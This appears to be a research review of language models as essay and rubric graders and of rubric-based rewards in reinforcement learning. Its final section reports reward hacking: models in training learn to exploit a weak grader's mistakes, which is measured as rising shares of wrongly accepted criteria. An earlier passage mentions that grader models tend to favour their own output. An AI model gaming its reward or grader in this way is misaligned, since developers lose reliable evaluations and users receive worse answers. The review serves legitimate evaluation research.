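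OpRaise also found small but significant positive links between the models' marks and essay length, sentence complexity and range of vocabulary. The human marks had almost no relationship with these features. In this sample, then, the models responded to length more than people did, unlike in the American school essays.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark physics exam answers, plots and 275 short essays grouped into 55 scripts. The rank correlation with human markers was above .6 on exam questions with no model solution and above .83 on plots. The models' ranking of the essay scripts was almost unrelated to the human ranking.

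With only 55 scripts, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about .27, so the models may have had a slight ability to rank the essays. The human marks were in steps of five, which produces many ties. Yeadon and colleagues stress that unreliable human marks limit what anyone can conclude. The exam answers were also an artificial test, because earlier AI models had written them. Still, a model that marks physics problems well may mark physics essays poorly.

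### Marks squeezed towards the middle

OpRaise, Mathew and colleagues, and Kucia and colleagues all report compression, meaning that models use less of the scale than people do. Here are invented marks from a human reader and two programs for five essays. In Britain, 70 or more usually earns a First, and each class below that covers ten marks, down to a fail below 40.

| | Human reader | Compressing program | Shuffling program |
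|---|---|---|---|
| Essay V | 38 | 50 | 52 |
| Essay W | 52 | 57 | 86 |
| Essay X | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Essay Y | 72 | 67 | 38 |
| Essay Z | 86 | 74 | 72 |
| Average | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Standard deviation | 16.4 | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| Correlation with reader | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | – | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Same class as reader | – | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The compressing program halves each essay's distance from the average mark. As a result, it passes essay V, which the reader failed, and denies essay Y a First. Yet its average matches the reader's, its correlation with the reader is perfect, and its kappa of .80 is above the .70 threshold in ETS's guidelines. The shuffling program gives the same five marks as the reader but to the wrong essays, so its marks are worthless even though their average and spread match the reader's. An evaluation therefore needs to report the average, the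 spread and the correlation, since each can look good while another is bad.

OpRaise measured compression with a score on which 1 means that a model's marks are as spread out as the human ones. The scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. On average, every model marked an essay several marks too low if its human mark was 75 and several too high if it was 50. OpRaise also tested 27 combinations of prompt settings, some of which described the usual distribution of marks or warned against bunching marks together. Some compression remained even with the best prompts.

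Compression can't explain most of the disagreement in OpRaise's results, though. By the formula above, a model with a perfect correlation, the right average and a spread of 0.47 would still have a kappa of .77. The actual kappas were between .33 and .61, so the models and the markers must also have disagreed substantially about which essays were better. Stretching the models' marks to match the human spread, as e-rater does in its last step, would produce more Firsts and fails but often give them to the wrong students.

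Some apparent compression is also harmless. Suppose that two human markers have the same average and spread and correlate at .50. Essays that the first marker puts 14 marks above average will average only 7 above for the second. The second marker seems to raise weak essays and lower strong ones, but this happens with any two imperfectly correlated sets of marks. Mathew and colleagues use graphs of this pattern as evidence of compression, but the graphs need to be read together with the standard deviations.

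A model's marks can have a smaller standard deviation than a single reader's without being at fault, because random deviations spread out the reader's marks. If two readers correlate at .50, a program that exactly reproduced the average judgement of many readers would have a standard deviation √.50 = 0.71 times that of one reader. Some of OpRaise's compression scores are near that value. Comparing the models with the average of several readers would show how much of the compression comes from avoiding extreme marks and how much from the absence of human random deviations.

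Models don't always compress the range of marks, either. In the physics study, the models' essay marks were harsher and more spread out than the human marks when the models were given no examples. With marked examples, their average moved close to the human average and their spread shrank below the human spread. The average error can improve this way while the ranking stays as bad as before, as happened here.

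### Totals that match and components that don't

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant on 50 first-year bioscience essays. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, including content, organisation and presentation, and the models scored the same criteria. Both sets of scores were combined into totals using the same fixed weights.

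Each model was tested under four conditions. It marked each essay in a new chat with only the rubric, marked all the essays in a single chat, was given human marks as examples, or was given human marks with feedback. The average human total was 66.1, and the models' averages ranged from 3.6 marks below that to 7.3 above, depending on the model and condition. The averages for single criteria differed more, from 8 marks below the human average for presentation to 16.1 above it for content.

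An essay's total mark can be more accurate than its marks on individual criteria because errors can cancel. If a model gives an essay 15 marks too many for content and 15 too few for presentation, and the two have equal weight, these errors don't affect the total. Suppose the total is the average of seven criteria, and the errors on them are independent, each with a standard deviation of 10 marks. The error in the total then has a standard deviation of 10 ÷ √7, or about 3.8 marks. Errors that affect every criterion in the same direction, such as general leniency, don't cancel.

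The student in that example would still get feedback to work on presentation when the real problem was content. The totals might also stop matching in a class of students who present their work well but have little to say, because the model's errors from undervaluing presentation and overvaluing content may no longer offset each other. Agreement on totals supports using the totals for similar students, but not using the component scores as feedback, which Kane would treat as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

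The averages also hid large errors on individual essays. Total marks ranged from 24 too low to 21 too high, and organisation marks from 37 too low to 40 too high. Kay and colleagues estimate that the model's mark rose by only about 0.04 for each extra mark the human marker gave. At that rate, a model would give about 66 to an essay with a human total of 50, and about 67 to one with a human total of 80.

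Kay and colleagues attribute this to compression and say that the models broadly distinguished better essays from weaker ones. That seems generous. If their estimate works like an ordinary regression slope, it equals the correlation between model and human marks multiplied by the ratio of the model's spread to the human spread. The models kept between 28% and 76% of the human spread on the criteria, so the correlation would be roughly .05 to .14. If the models had only compressed their marks, the correlation would be much higher.

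The human marks may explain some of the disagreement. Each essay had only one marker, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from that marker's own inconsistency, and scores for single criteria are usually less reliable than totals. Both totals were also weighted sums, and nobody judged the essays as wholes, so the study only tests whether a model can reproduce an academic's rubric marking.

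### Choosing the better essay

All the studies so far asked models to score each essay. No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement mostly for schools in England, asks them to choose between two essays and gets better results. Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and chief executive, report in *The black box of AI assessment* that its AI judges agree with human judges on 82–83% of pairs of creative writing, compared with about 85% for two humans. These figures are the company's own.

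Their other evidence comes from following children over time. Children's writing is known to improve quickly at first and then more slowly, and the AI judges' scores for Australian pupils in Years 2 to 6 followed this curve closely. Pupils' scores also correlated from one session to the next about as well with AI judges as with human judges.

The growth curve is fairly weak evidence, because older children also write more. Software that counted words might well produce a similar curve, and pupils who wrote longer essays in one session would tend to do so in the next. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that a reliable AI could in principle be measuring length. They say they have tried to think of a way to get an undeserved top mark from the AI judges and haven't found one. This is only partly reassuring, because Perelman and others needed some effort to show how easily e-rater could be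 fooled.

No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* describes a more informative comparison. About 23,000 pupils took a Year 2 writing assessment in February, judged only by people, and a Year 3 assessment in October, judged by both people and AI. The company reports that both sets of October scores correlated highly with the February scores. This resembles Attali and Burstein's test with two essays by the same pupil, and it shows that the AI judges respond to something stable that human judges also respond to. It can't rule out that length influenced both groups.

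Almost half the schools chose to use AI judges for the Year 3 assessment. Both groups averaged 493, but the standard deviation was 39 with AI judges and 46 without. Because the schools decided for themselves, the pupils in the two groups may have differed. Still, the result hints that AI judges can narrow the spread of scores somewhat even when they have no scale with extremes to avoid.

Results from other trials were similar. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* describes one with 5,251 pupils, mostly aged 11 or 12, in which the AI matched 81% of 3,640 human decisions. People had agreed with each other 87% of the time in the company's previous assessment of that age group. In a history assessment with about 4,000 pupils, where the AI also had to judge subject knowledge, its agreement with people was lower, at 77%.

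If two people agree on 85% of pairs, the agreement ceiling is between 85% and 92%, depending on how their disagreements are spread across the pairs. The AI judges, at 82–83%, would be 2 to 10 points below it. Some of the remaining disagreements are human mistakes. According to No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, the person was wrong in all the very large ones, for instance because a good essay was hard to read. But the company decided which side was wrong, and its staff knew which judgement came from the AI.

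The AI can also judge a text that the child didn't write. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that the software sometimes improves handwritten work when transcribing it, adding sense that wasn't there. The company recommends that people make 10% of the judgements, so that every piece gets two human judgements. It says it has published peer-reviewed research on its approach, but a stronger test would be for outside researchers to repeat the comparison with their own essays and judges.

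### Why the results differ

Language models may be better at comparing essays than at marking them. No More Marking tried both. When it asked AI to mark essays on a scale, pupils' scores from one assessment to the next correlated at only .5, compared with .7 or more for human comparative judgement. However, the marking trials came before the comparison trials, and the models have improved since. JudgmentBench, the study of legal work, provides better evidence because it tested the same models on both methods. They did much better with comparisons, although length may explain part of the advantage.

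The headline figures also exaggerate the gap, because 82% of pairs and a kappa of .42 are on different scales. If marks follow a bell curve and two graders' marks correlate at r, the graders will put two randomly chosen essays in the same order with probability ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π (angle in radians). By this formula, OpRaise's correlations correspond to about 73% of pairs at Cambridge, 67% at Nottingham and 62% at Manchester Metropolitan. On the Hewlett essays, Llama 3's correlation of .57 corresponds to 69%, and the human raters' correlation of .72 corresponds to 76%.

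On this rough scale, Llama 3 was about 7 points behind the human raters, while No More Marking's AI judges were 2 or 3 points behind theirs. The company's results are still better, but some of the difference between 69% and 82% arises because its human judges also agreed more often. Young children's writing ranges from a few broken sentences to fluent stories, and it is easy to choose the better of two very different pieces. Undergraduates in one subject have all got through school and an admissions process, so their essays are closer in quality.

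Agreement between models and human markers clearly depends on the type of work, but not simply on whether it comes from a school or a university. Kappas for school essays range from .60 to almost zero, with weaker models at the low end, and those for university essays in OpRaise range from .33 to .61. The Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams, those from Manchester Metropolitan were coursework, and Nottingham's were a mixture, according to Student Voice AI's company blog post *Cambridge AI marking study finds gaps in agreement with human grades* (2026). The gap between universities could therefore come from the assignments, the students or the human markers. Mathew and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Gaggioli and colleagues, in which several models had kappas near zero with human marks on Italian university essays.

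Prompt wording affects grading unpredictably. Kucia and colleagues found that giving Llama 3.1 70B the full marking guide raised its kappa for holistic marks from .53 to .60. The guide usually reduced agreement on component scores, however, and agreement on cohesion fell from .57 to .41. They suspect that long descriptions of six traits interfere with one another. Mathew and colleagues found that adding two marked example essays helped a little in some cases but not in others. Kay and colleagues got the highest averages and the strongest compression when a model marked one essay after another in the same chat. A teacher could easily do that without knowing that it affects the marks.

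None of these studies trained a model on marked essays. Automated scorers trained that way did well on the Hewlett essays, so training would probably improve many of the figures here, though the model would also learn the readers' habits.

| Study | Work | Models tested | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kucia and colleagues | School and learner essays | Llama 3.1 (three sizes), GPT-OSS (two sizes) | Kappa up to .60 for holistic marks |
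| Mathew and colleagues | School and learner essays | GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2, 3 and 4 | Kappa up to .34 |
| OpRaise | Psychology essays | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | Kappa .33 to .61 |
| Kay and colleagues | Bioscience essays | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Instant | Totals up to 24 marks apart |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics essays | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1 | Rank correlation near zero |
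| Christodoulou and Wheadon | Children's writing, in pairs | Not named | 82–83% of pairs |

The newest models in these essay studies are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have since released stronger models, but it is an open question whether they mark essays better. Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement from one generation to the next, and the near-zero result for physics essays came from models that were among the best available in late 2025. But Claude Opus 4.8 was far better than GPT-5.4 at recovering the intended order of the legal answers in JudgmentBench. No More Marking credits its own progress more to cheaper models, which let it have each piece judged many times, than to better ones.

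## Do rubrics bring model graders closer to experts?

Most of the essay studies applied one general rubric to every essay, but developers who test language models on medical, legal or scientific work often have experts write a separate rubric for each question, to specify exactly what the grader should look for. Many of these developers have checked whether a model applies the criteria as experts do, but few have checked whether the total scores match experts' overall judgements of the same answers.

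### How HealthBench awards points

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report more than 48,000 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many and cover general matters, such as referring a patient to emergency care.

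The grader, GPT-4.1, checks each criterion in a separate request and answers yes or no. The points add up to a score as in the paracetamol example in the first section. A model's overall score is the average of its scores across conversations, so a conversation with 4 criteria counts as much as one with 40.

Published descriptions differ on what happens to negative scores. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative score to zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets an individual conversation's score stay below zero. If a model scores −0.4 on one conversation and 0.8 on another, its average is 0.4 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second, so a harmful answer counts for more under the second rule.

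OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's verdicts on single criteria against physicians' verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas report a macro-F1 of .709 and agreement with physicians of 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement between physicians. But the physicians judged only HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. When *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's medical summaries, 85% of the criteria had been written for individual conversations. Some of these may be easier for a model to check than the consensus criteria because they name a specific fact, and others may require more medical knowledge, but the published figures don't show which.

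Other benchmarks have copied HealthBench's check. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tests Chinese medical models, also compares verdicts criterion by criterion. Neither check shows whether the total scores match physicians' overall verdicts.

Answer length gives a concrete reason to worry about the totals. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, warns that HealthBench scores can be sensitive to length and therefore also reports adjusted scores:

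adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, c is 0.0000784, so every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 7.8 points out of 100. Here is the effect on two models. The scores before adjustment are calculated from the other figures.

| | KMed-31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (characters) | 4,100 | 1,700 |
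| Score before adjustment | about 42 | about 39 |
| Score after adjustment | 25.25 | 41.21 |

The adjustment turns a narrow lead for KMed-31B into a large deficit. A longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion, but a patient may find it harder to use. Neither ranking comes from physicians. If physicians chose between pairs of these answers without seeing the rubric, their choices would show which set of totals is closer to their overall view.

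### Comparing whole professional documents

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, collected verdicts of that kind for professional work. Experts in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and the results include spreadsheets, slide decks and technical drawings. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work.

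These experts could consider anything they thought important, including style and layout. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Each of these comparisons took an expert more than an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks, or about 2,000 hours of expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. They counted full agreement if the grader and an expert chose the same piece, and half agreement if one chose a winner and the other declared a tie. By this measure, the grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%.

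A gap of 5 points is larger than it sounds, because guessing would score about 50% if wins and losses were equally common. The agreement ceiling may also be well above 70.8%. Ignoring ties, a perfect grader could agree with a single expert on 71% to 82% of pairs, depending on how the experts' disagreements are spread, so the automated grader is 5 to 17 points short.

The grader also agreed less with experts on work by the more capable OpenAI models. The difficulty of telling good work apart from a professional's doesn't fully explain this, since the grader came closer to the experts' own level of agreement on models from other companies. Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models often favour their own output, which would be particularly harmful in a benchmark that compares companies' models. They still recommend human experts for grading.

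GDPval has the holistic verdicts that HealthBench's check lacks, but Patwardhan and colleagues didn't compare grading with and without a rubric. JudgmentBench made that comparison for legal work, and its model graders recovered the intended order of the answers better without a rubric.

### RubricsTree

Zhang and colleagues report a much better result for rubrics with RubricsTree, their grading system for a health assistant that uses wearable-device data. Experts led by a physician reviewed 4,000 real user questions and arranged more than 100 yes-or-no criteria in a tree, with broad abilities at the top and specific checks at the bottom. A language model picks the relevant criteria for each question.

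The weights come from dividing the total equally at each fork of the tree. If a tree has four main branches, a criterion that shares its branch with one other gets an eighth of the total, and one that shares its branch with nine others gets a fortieth. Nobody has to choose weights by hand, but a criterion's weight then depends on how finely the experts divided its branch, which may have little to do with how much harm a failure would cause.

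Zhang and colleagues compared RubricsTree with an earlier grader that scored answers on general principles. They used six experts who had not helped build the tree. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers, was .291 for the earlier grader and .876 for RubricsTree. Kappa, which they calculated for single criteria, was higher for RubricsTree on every type of question.

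| Type of question | Kappa with general principles | Kappa with RubricsTree |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | .567 | 1.000 |
| Action plan | .364 | .806 |
| Symptoms | .540 | .724 |
| Explanation | .304 | .657 |
| All | .431 | .787 |

However, the experts' scores seem to have been rubric scores too. Zhang and colleagues say that RubricsTree has both experts and models verify specific points instead of giving holistic scores. If the experts did this, the intraclass correlation of .876 shows that the model and the experts get similar totals from the same criteria. It isn't evidence that the experts would have ranked the answers in that order without the tree.

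In another experiment, which didn't depend on the experts' scores, Zhang and colleagues gave the assistant inappropriate instructions or inaccurate data about the user to see whether its answers would score lower. With RubricsTree, the score fell in more than 93% of cases, while the earlier grader often missed the problem. Any drop counted, however small, so the test shows that RubricsTree detects these faults but not that it lowers the score as much as a doctor would.

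### How much of the work does the answer key do?

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed parts of the rubric to find out which mattered. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then graded all the answers. With the full rubrics, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the choice of grader explained 0.2%. More expensive models gave nearly the same scores.

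For 12 of the questions, Lin then had the graders work without the list of criteria, and finally without the official answer as well.

| What the grader sees | Intraclass correlation | Change in average score (share of full marks) |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | .880 | – |
| Official answer only | .888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | .628 | +0.074 |

Without either, the graders became more generous and gave the answers more similar marks. On questions where the marks had clearly differed between answers, the typical spread of marks shrank to 68% of its former size. The same shrinkage across the whole set would by itself lower the intraclass correlation from .880 to about .77. The graders must therefore also have disagreed more about individual answers.

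Removing the criteria made no measurable difference, so this is better evidence for answer keys than for lists of criteria. It is also weak evidence about essays, because the examining boards publish no official answers for essays and translations. Lin had no human raters. The model graders gave blank answer sheets zero and the official answers 99% of full marks, which suggests they are accurate at the two ends of the scale but doesn't show whether they grade the answers in between accurately.

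An answer key helps because a criterion can name a topic without specifying the correct answer. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in tasks such as summarising legal cases and writing clinical notes. For example, one criterion requires a case summary to state the remedy sought. A grader with only that criterion might accept a summary that gives the wrong remedy, so the method compares each item with the same item in an expert's summary.

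The models' work contained material on more than 67% of the required items, but the best model's average F1 score was 26.8% when a grader compared the content with the expert's. The same work would score far higher under a rubric that only checked whether the topics were present.

Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4o for these comparisons and justified the choice by its close agreement with Gemini 2.0 Flash (kappas from .81 to .89). The reference texts came from experts, but this check only compared one model with another.

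### Research reports

Graders can differ considerably even when experts have written detailed criteria. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models grade reports by three AI research systems on 65 questions about AI research. Experienced researchers wrote the 931 weighted criteria. The last column of the table shows how a third model graded the same systems earlier.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
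|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI DeepResearch | .620 | .771 | .703 |
| Gemini DeepResearch | .692 | .810 | .693 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | .579 | .618 | .441 |

The two newer graders ranked the systems in the same order, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores showed a statistically significant gap between the top two. The earlier grader put OpenAI's system slightly ahead. On individual criteria, the newer graders agreed 78.5% of the time (kappa = .53). They disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

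This is far more disagreement than Lin found. Exam questions with official answers leave less to interpret than a criterion about whether a report analyses a debate critically. But expert readers are likely to value critical analysis highly. The comparison was only between models, so it can't show which grader was closer to researchers' opinions.

### Changing the wording

If graders interpret a criterion differently, the obvious remedy is to write it better. Jessica Huynh and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, using three of the Hewlett essay tasks and 250 model-written answers to instructions. Three experts gave each of the 250 answers an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about its parts.

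The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. Each figure below compares a model with people who gave the same kind of score.

| Change to the grading | Work | Model | Tau before | Tau after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests for each criterion | Instructions | GPT-4o | .167 | .464 |
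| Separate requests for each criterion | Instructions | Llama 3.1 70B | .166 | .445 |
| Added context and three examples | Word choice in essays | GPT-4o | .452 | .554 |
| Added context and three examples | Word choice in essays | Llama 3.1 70B | .547 | .507 |
| Fewer examples in a general holistic rubric | Persuasive essays | GPT-4o | .437 | .387 |

The largest gains came from asking about one criterion at a time, as HealthBench does. When the models answered all the questions about an instruction at once, far too many of their answers were "yes". Huynh and colleagues attribute this to a kind of confirmation bias, in which an early impression affects every later verdict, much like the halo effect in human markers.

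Examples helped GPT-4o with essays but sometimes made Llama worse. They helped little with the yes-or-no questions about instructions, probably because the examples came from other instructions with different questions. Rao and Callison-Burch found a modest benefit in chemistry, where five marked examples raised a model's accuracy on single criteria from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. An older, much smaller model trained on marked answers had reached 86.8%.

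Splitting a holistic rubric into criteria did not reliably improve agreement with people. On the persuasive essays, where the holistic rubric was long and complicated, GPT-4o agreed better with people on most of the separate traits than on the overall score. On the other two essay tasks, which had simpler holistic rubrics, it agreed better on the overall score than on most traits. On the instructions, GPT-4o's tau was .536 for overall scores and .464 for separate questions.

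Clearer wording can also make models agree more with each other without bringing them closer to people. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They split each rubric into clauses and identified the ones the models disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 read the disputed items and the models' reasons, then rewrote those clauses. For comparison, it also rewrote the same number of clauses picked at random from the rest.

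The researchers measured agreement between the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They decided in advance to count only changes in alpha of at least .05.

| Work | Change in agreement between models | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +.069 | −.007 (tau) |
| HealthBench answers | −.012 | −.023 (macro-F1) |
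| Conversations | +.027 | +.005 (rank correlation) |

Only the rise for news summaries met their standard. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses did not produce a similar rise, so targeting the contested ones mattered. Yet agreement with people did not detectably improve on any of the three sets. On all three, it was slightly lower than after rewriting randomly chosen clauses, although the differences could be due to chance.

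This could happen if a rubric says that a summary should be coherent, and a model rewrites this as "each sentence should refer back to the one before". Every grader can apply the new clause in the same way, but experts may mean something else by coherence. The human ratings in this study were mostly for separate qualities or criteria, so the rewriting didn't bring the models closer to people even on these.

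Han and Kim also found that the five models' majority verdicts matched physicians' less well with the official HealthBench grading prompt (macro-F1 of .619) than with a plain version of the criteria, which scored .062 higher. The official prompt has the grader explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, which many developers would expect to help. The analysis was exploratory and used different models from the one OpenAI originally used, but it shows that a benchmark's agreement with physicians can depend on the prompt as well as the criteria.

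### Learning the weights

Even if a grader got every criterion right, someone would still have to decide how much each one counts. In Huynh and colleagues' data on instructions, three experts both gave overall scores and answered the yes-or-no questions, but the tau between their overall scores and their share of "yes" answers was only about .54. Huynh and colleagues suggest that equal weights may be part of the problem, because some parts of an instruction matter more than others. *GAPS* (2025), which describes another medical benchmark, criticizes HealthBench for having physicians weight the criteria without a transparent rationale.

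Learned aggregation tries to infer the weights from overall human verdicts. LLM-Rubric, an early system from 2024, used a language model's answers to several rubric questions to predict people's overall ratings. Other systems learn from choices between two pieces. They use the Bradley–Terry model but replace each piece's single quality value with a weighted sum of its component scores:

q = w(1) × x(1) + w(2) × x(2) + …

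Here each x is a component score and each w is a weight. The software looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose that literature review A scores 0.8 for coverage and 0.4 for synthesis, while review B scores 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 5 for coverage and 2 for synthesis, A's quality is 4.8 and B's is 4.6, so the model predicts that 55% of experts will prefer A. With the weights reversed, the values are 3.6 and 5.2, and the predicted share falls to 17%. If most experts prefer B, the second set of weights fits better.

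*SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to grade AI-written literature reviews in ten disciplines. It learns a separate set of weights for the outline, content and references in each discipline, 30 sets in all. Weights can't be negative, and a penalty discourages very large ones. These limits make the weights less likely to follow quirks in a small number of choices.

Thirty sets of weights need many comparisons, and reading two literature reviews takes a long time, so Guo and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro make the choices. It judged each pair in both orders because models can be biased towards whichever text comes first. Guo and colleagues report checking the resulting rubrics against the judgements of 30 PhD-level experts, an average of three per discipline. Even so, the weights come from one model's choices. If that model chooses long reviews more often than experts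 would, the criteria that long reviews tend to meet will get too much weight.

Weights can also fit human scores very well without reflecting holistic judgement. In the chemistry data that Rao and Callison-Burch used, teaching assistants had marked 1,240 student answers on yes-or-no criteria, but the data didn't include the weights. Regression on the assistants' total scores recovered weights close to whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variance for three of the four questions. The fit is so close because the totals were almost certainly weighted sums of the criteria to begin with. The recovered weights therefore show how the assistants added up points rather than how they judged each answer as a whole.

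Genuine holistic verdicts would be harder to fit but more informative. Researchers could learn the weights from verdicts on some answers and test them on verdicts on others. Dawes's work on simple sums suggests testing equal weights too. If equal weights predict the second set of verdicts about as well, there is little reason to prefer the learned ones.

Learned weights also reproduce any bias in the verdicts, such as a preference for longer answers. The result is still a weighted sum, so the problem of high scores on some components making up for low scores on others remains. And weights can't separate answers with nearly identical component scores, which was the main difficulty with the lawyers' rubrics in JudgmentBench.

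They also cannot make up for a missing criterion, such as one of Sadler's emergent criteria. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that people who evaluate AI output add, split and revise criteria as they see more of it. The paper presents a tool that lets users revise a rubric this way, with a model's feedback on both the writing and the rubric. A team that combined this approach with learned aggregation would have to score the earlier answers on each new criterion and refit the weights.

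## What happens when a model is trained to raise its rubric score?

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it attempt a task many times and making the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. It has worked best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Software can't check medical advice or a research plan in the same way, so developers have started to use rubric scores as the reward. Chen and colleagues add that rubrics can help even when an answer is checkable, because a right-or-wrong reward ignores the reasoning behind it. The risk is that the model learns to fool the grader, as people have tried to do with the essay-scoring software e-rater. They had to guess what raised their scores, but a model in training can find out by trial and error over thousands of prompts.

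### One step of training

A training step starts with a prompt, such as the parent's question about paracetamol from the first section. The model writes several answers to it, usually 8 or 16, without seeing the rubric. A model grader that does see the rubric gives a verdict on each criterion for each answer, and a weighted sum turns the verdicts into a reward. The most common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others in its group:

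advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, training updates the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. This repeats for hundreds of steps, each with many prompts. Here is one group of four answers, scored with the paracetamol rubric.

| Answer | Correct dose? | Reward | Advantage |
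|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the dose | no | 0.64 | +1.09 |
| Dose and warning signs only | yes | 0.60 | +0.78 |
| Warning signs, fluids and plain language | no | 0.44 | −0.47 |
| Everything except the dose, plus aspirin | no | 0.32 | −1.41 |

The update rightly moves the model away from recommending aspirin, but it also favours the answer without a correct dose over the one with it. A complete answer would have earned 1.00, but the method can only reinforce answers that the model writes. If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

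### Rubrics as Rewards

This form of training goes back to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), although other groups were working on similar checklists at the time. The team, at Scale AI, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini graded the trained models' answers.

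Gunjal and colleagues compared training on a rubric score with training on a grader's direct score from 1 to 10. They report that rubric training gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. In another experiment, they trained on some HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
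|---|---|
| Direct score | 23.9% |
| Direct score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. This fits Lin's finding that grading depends heavily on an answer key.

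In the best version in these experiments, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points, so the reward was closer to a holistic judgement made with a checklist at hand. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have done well on the test too. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence in this respect, because its multiple-choice questions have fixed answers.

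### When the training grader is wrong

A model can raise its rubric score without giving better answers, which is a form of reward hacking. It can exploit a grader that marks criteria as met when they aren't, or it can meet the criteria while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, designed their study to separate the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science prompts, using automatically generated rubrics. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers with the same rubrics, so any difference in score had to come from the grader. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of verdicts in medicine and 75.8% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% in both.

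Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had accepted since the previous check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These shares probably overstate how much the model learned to exploit its grader. A random grading mistake counts as a new acceptance if the grader didn't make it at the previous check, and such mistakes make up more of the new acceptances once real improvement slows.

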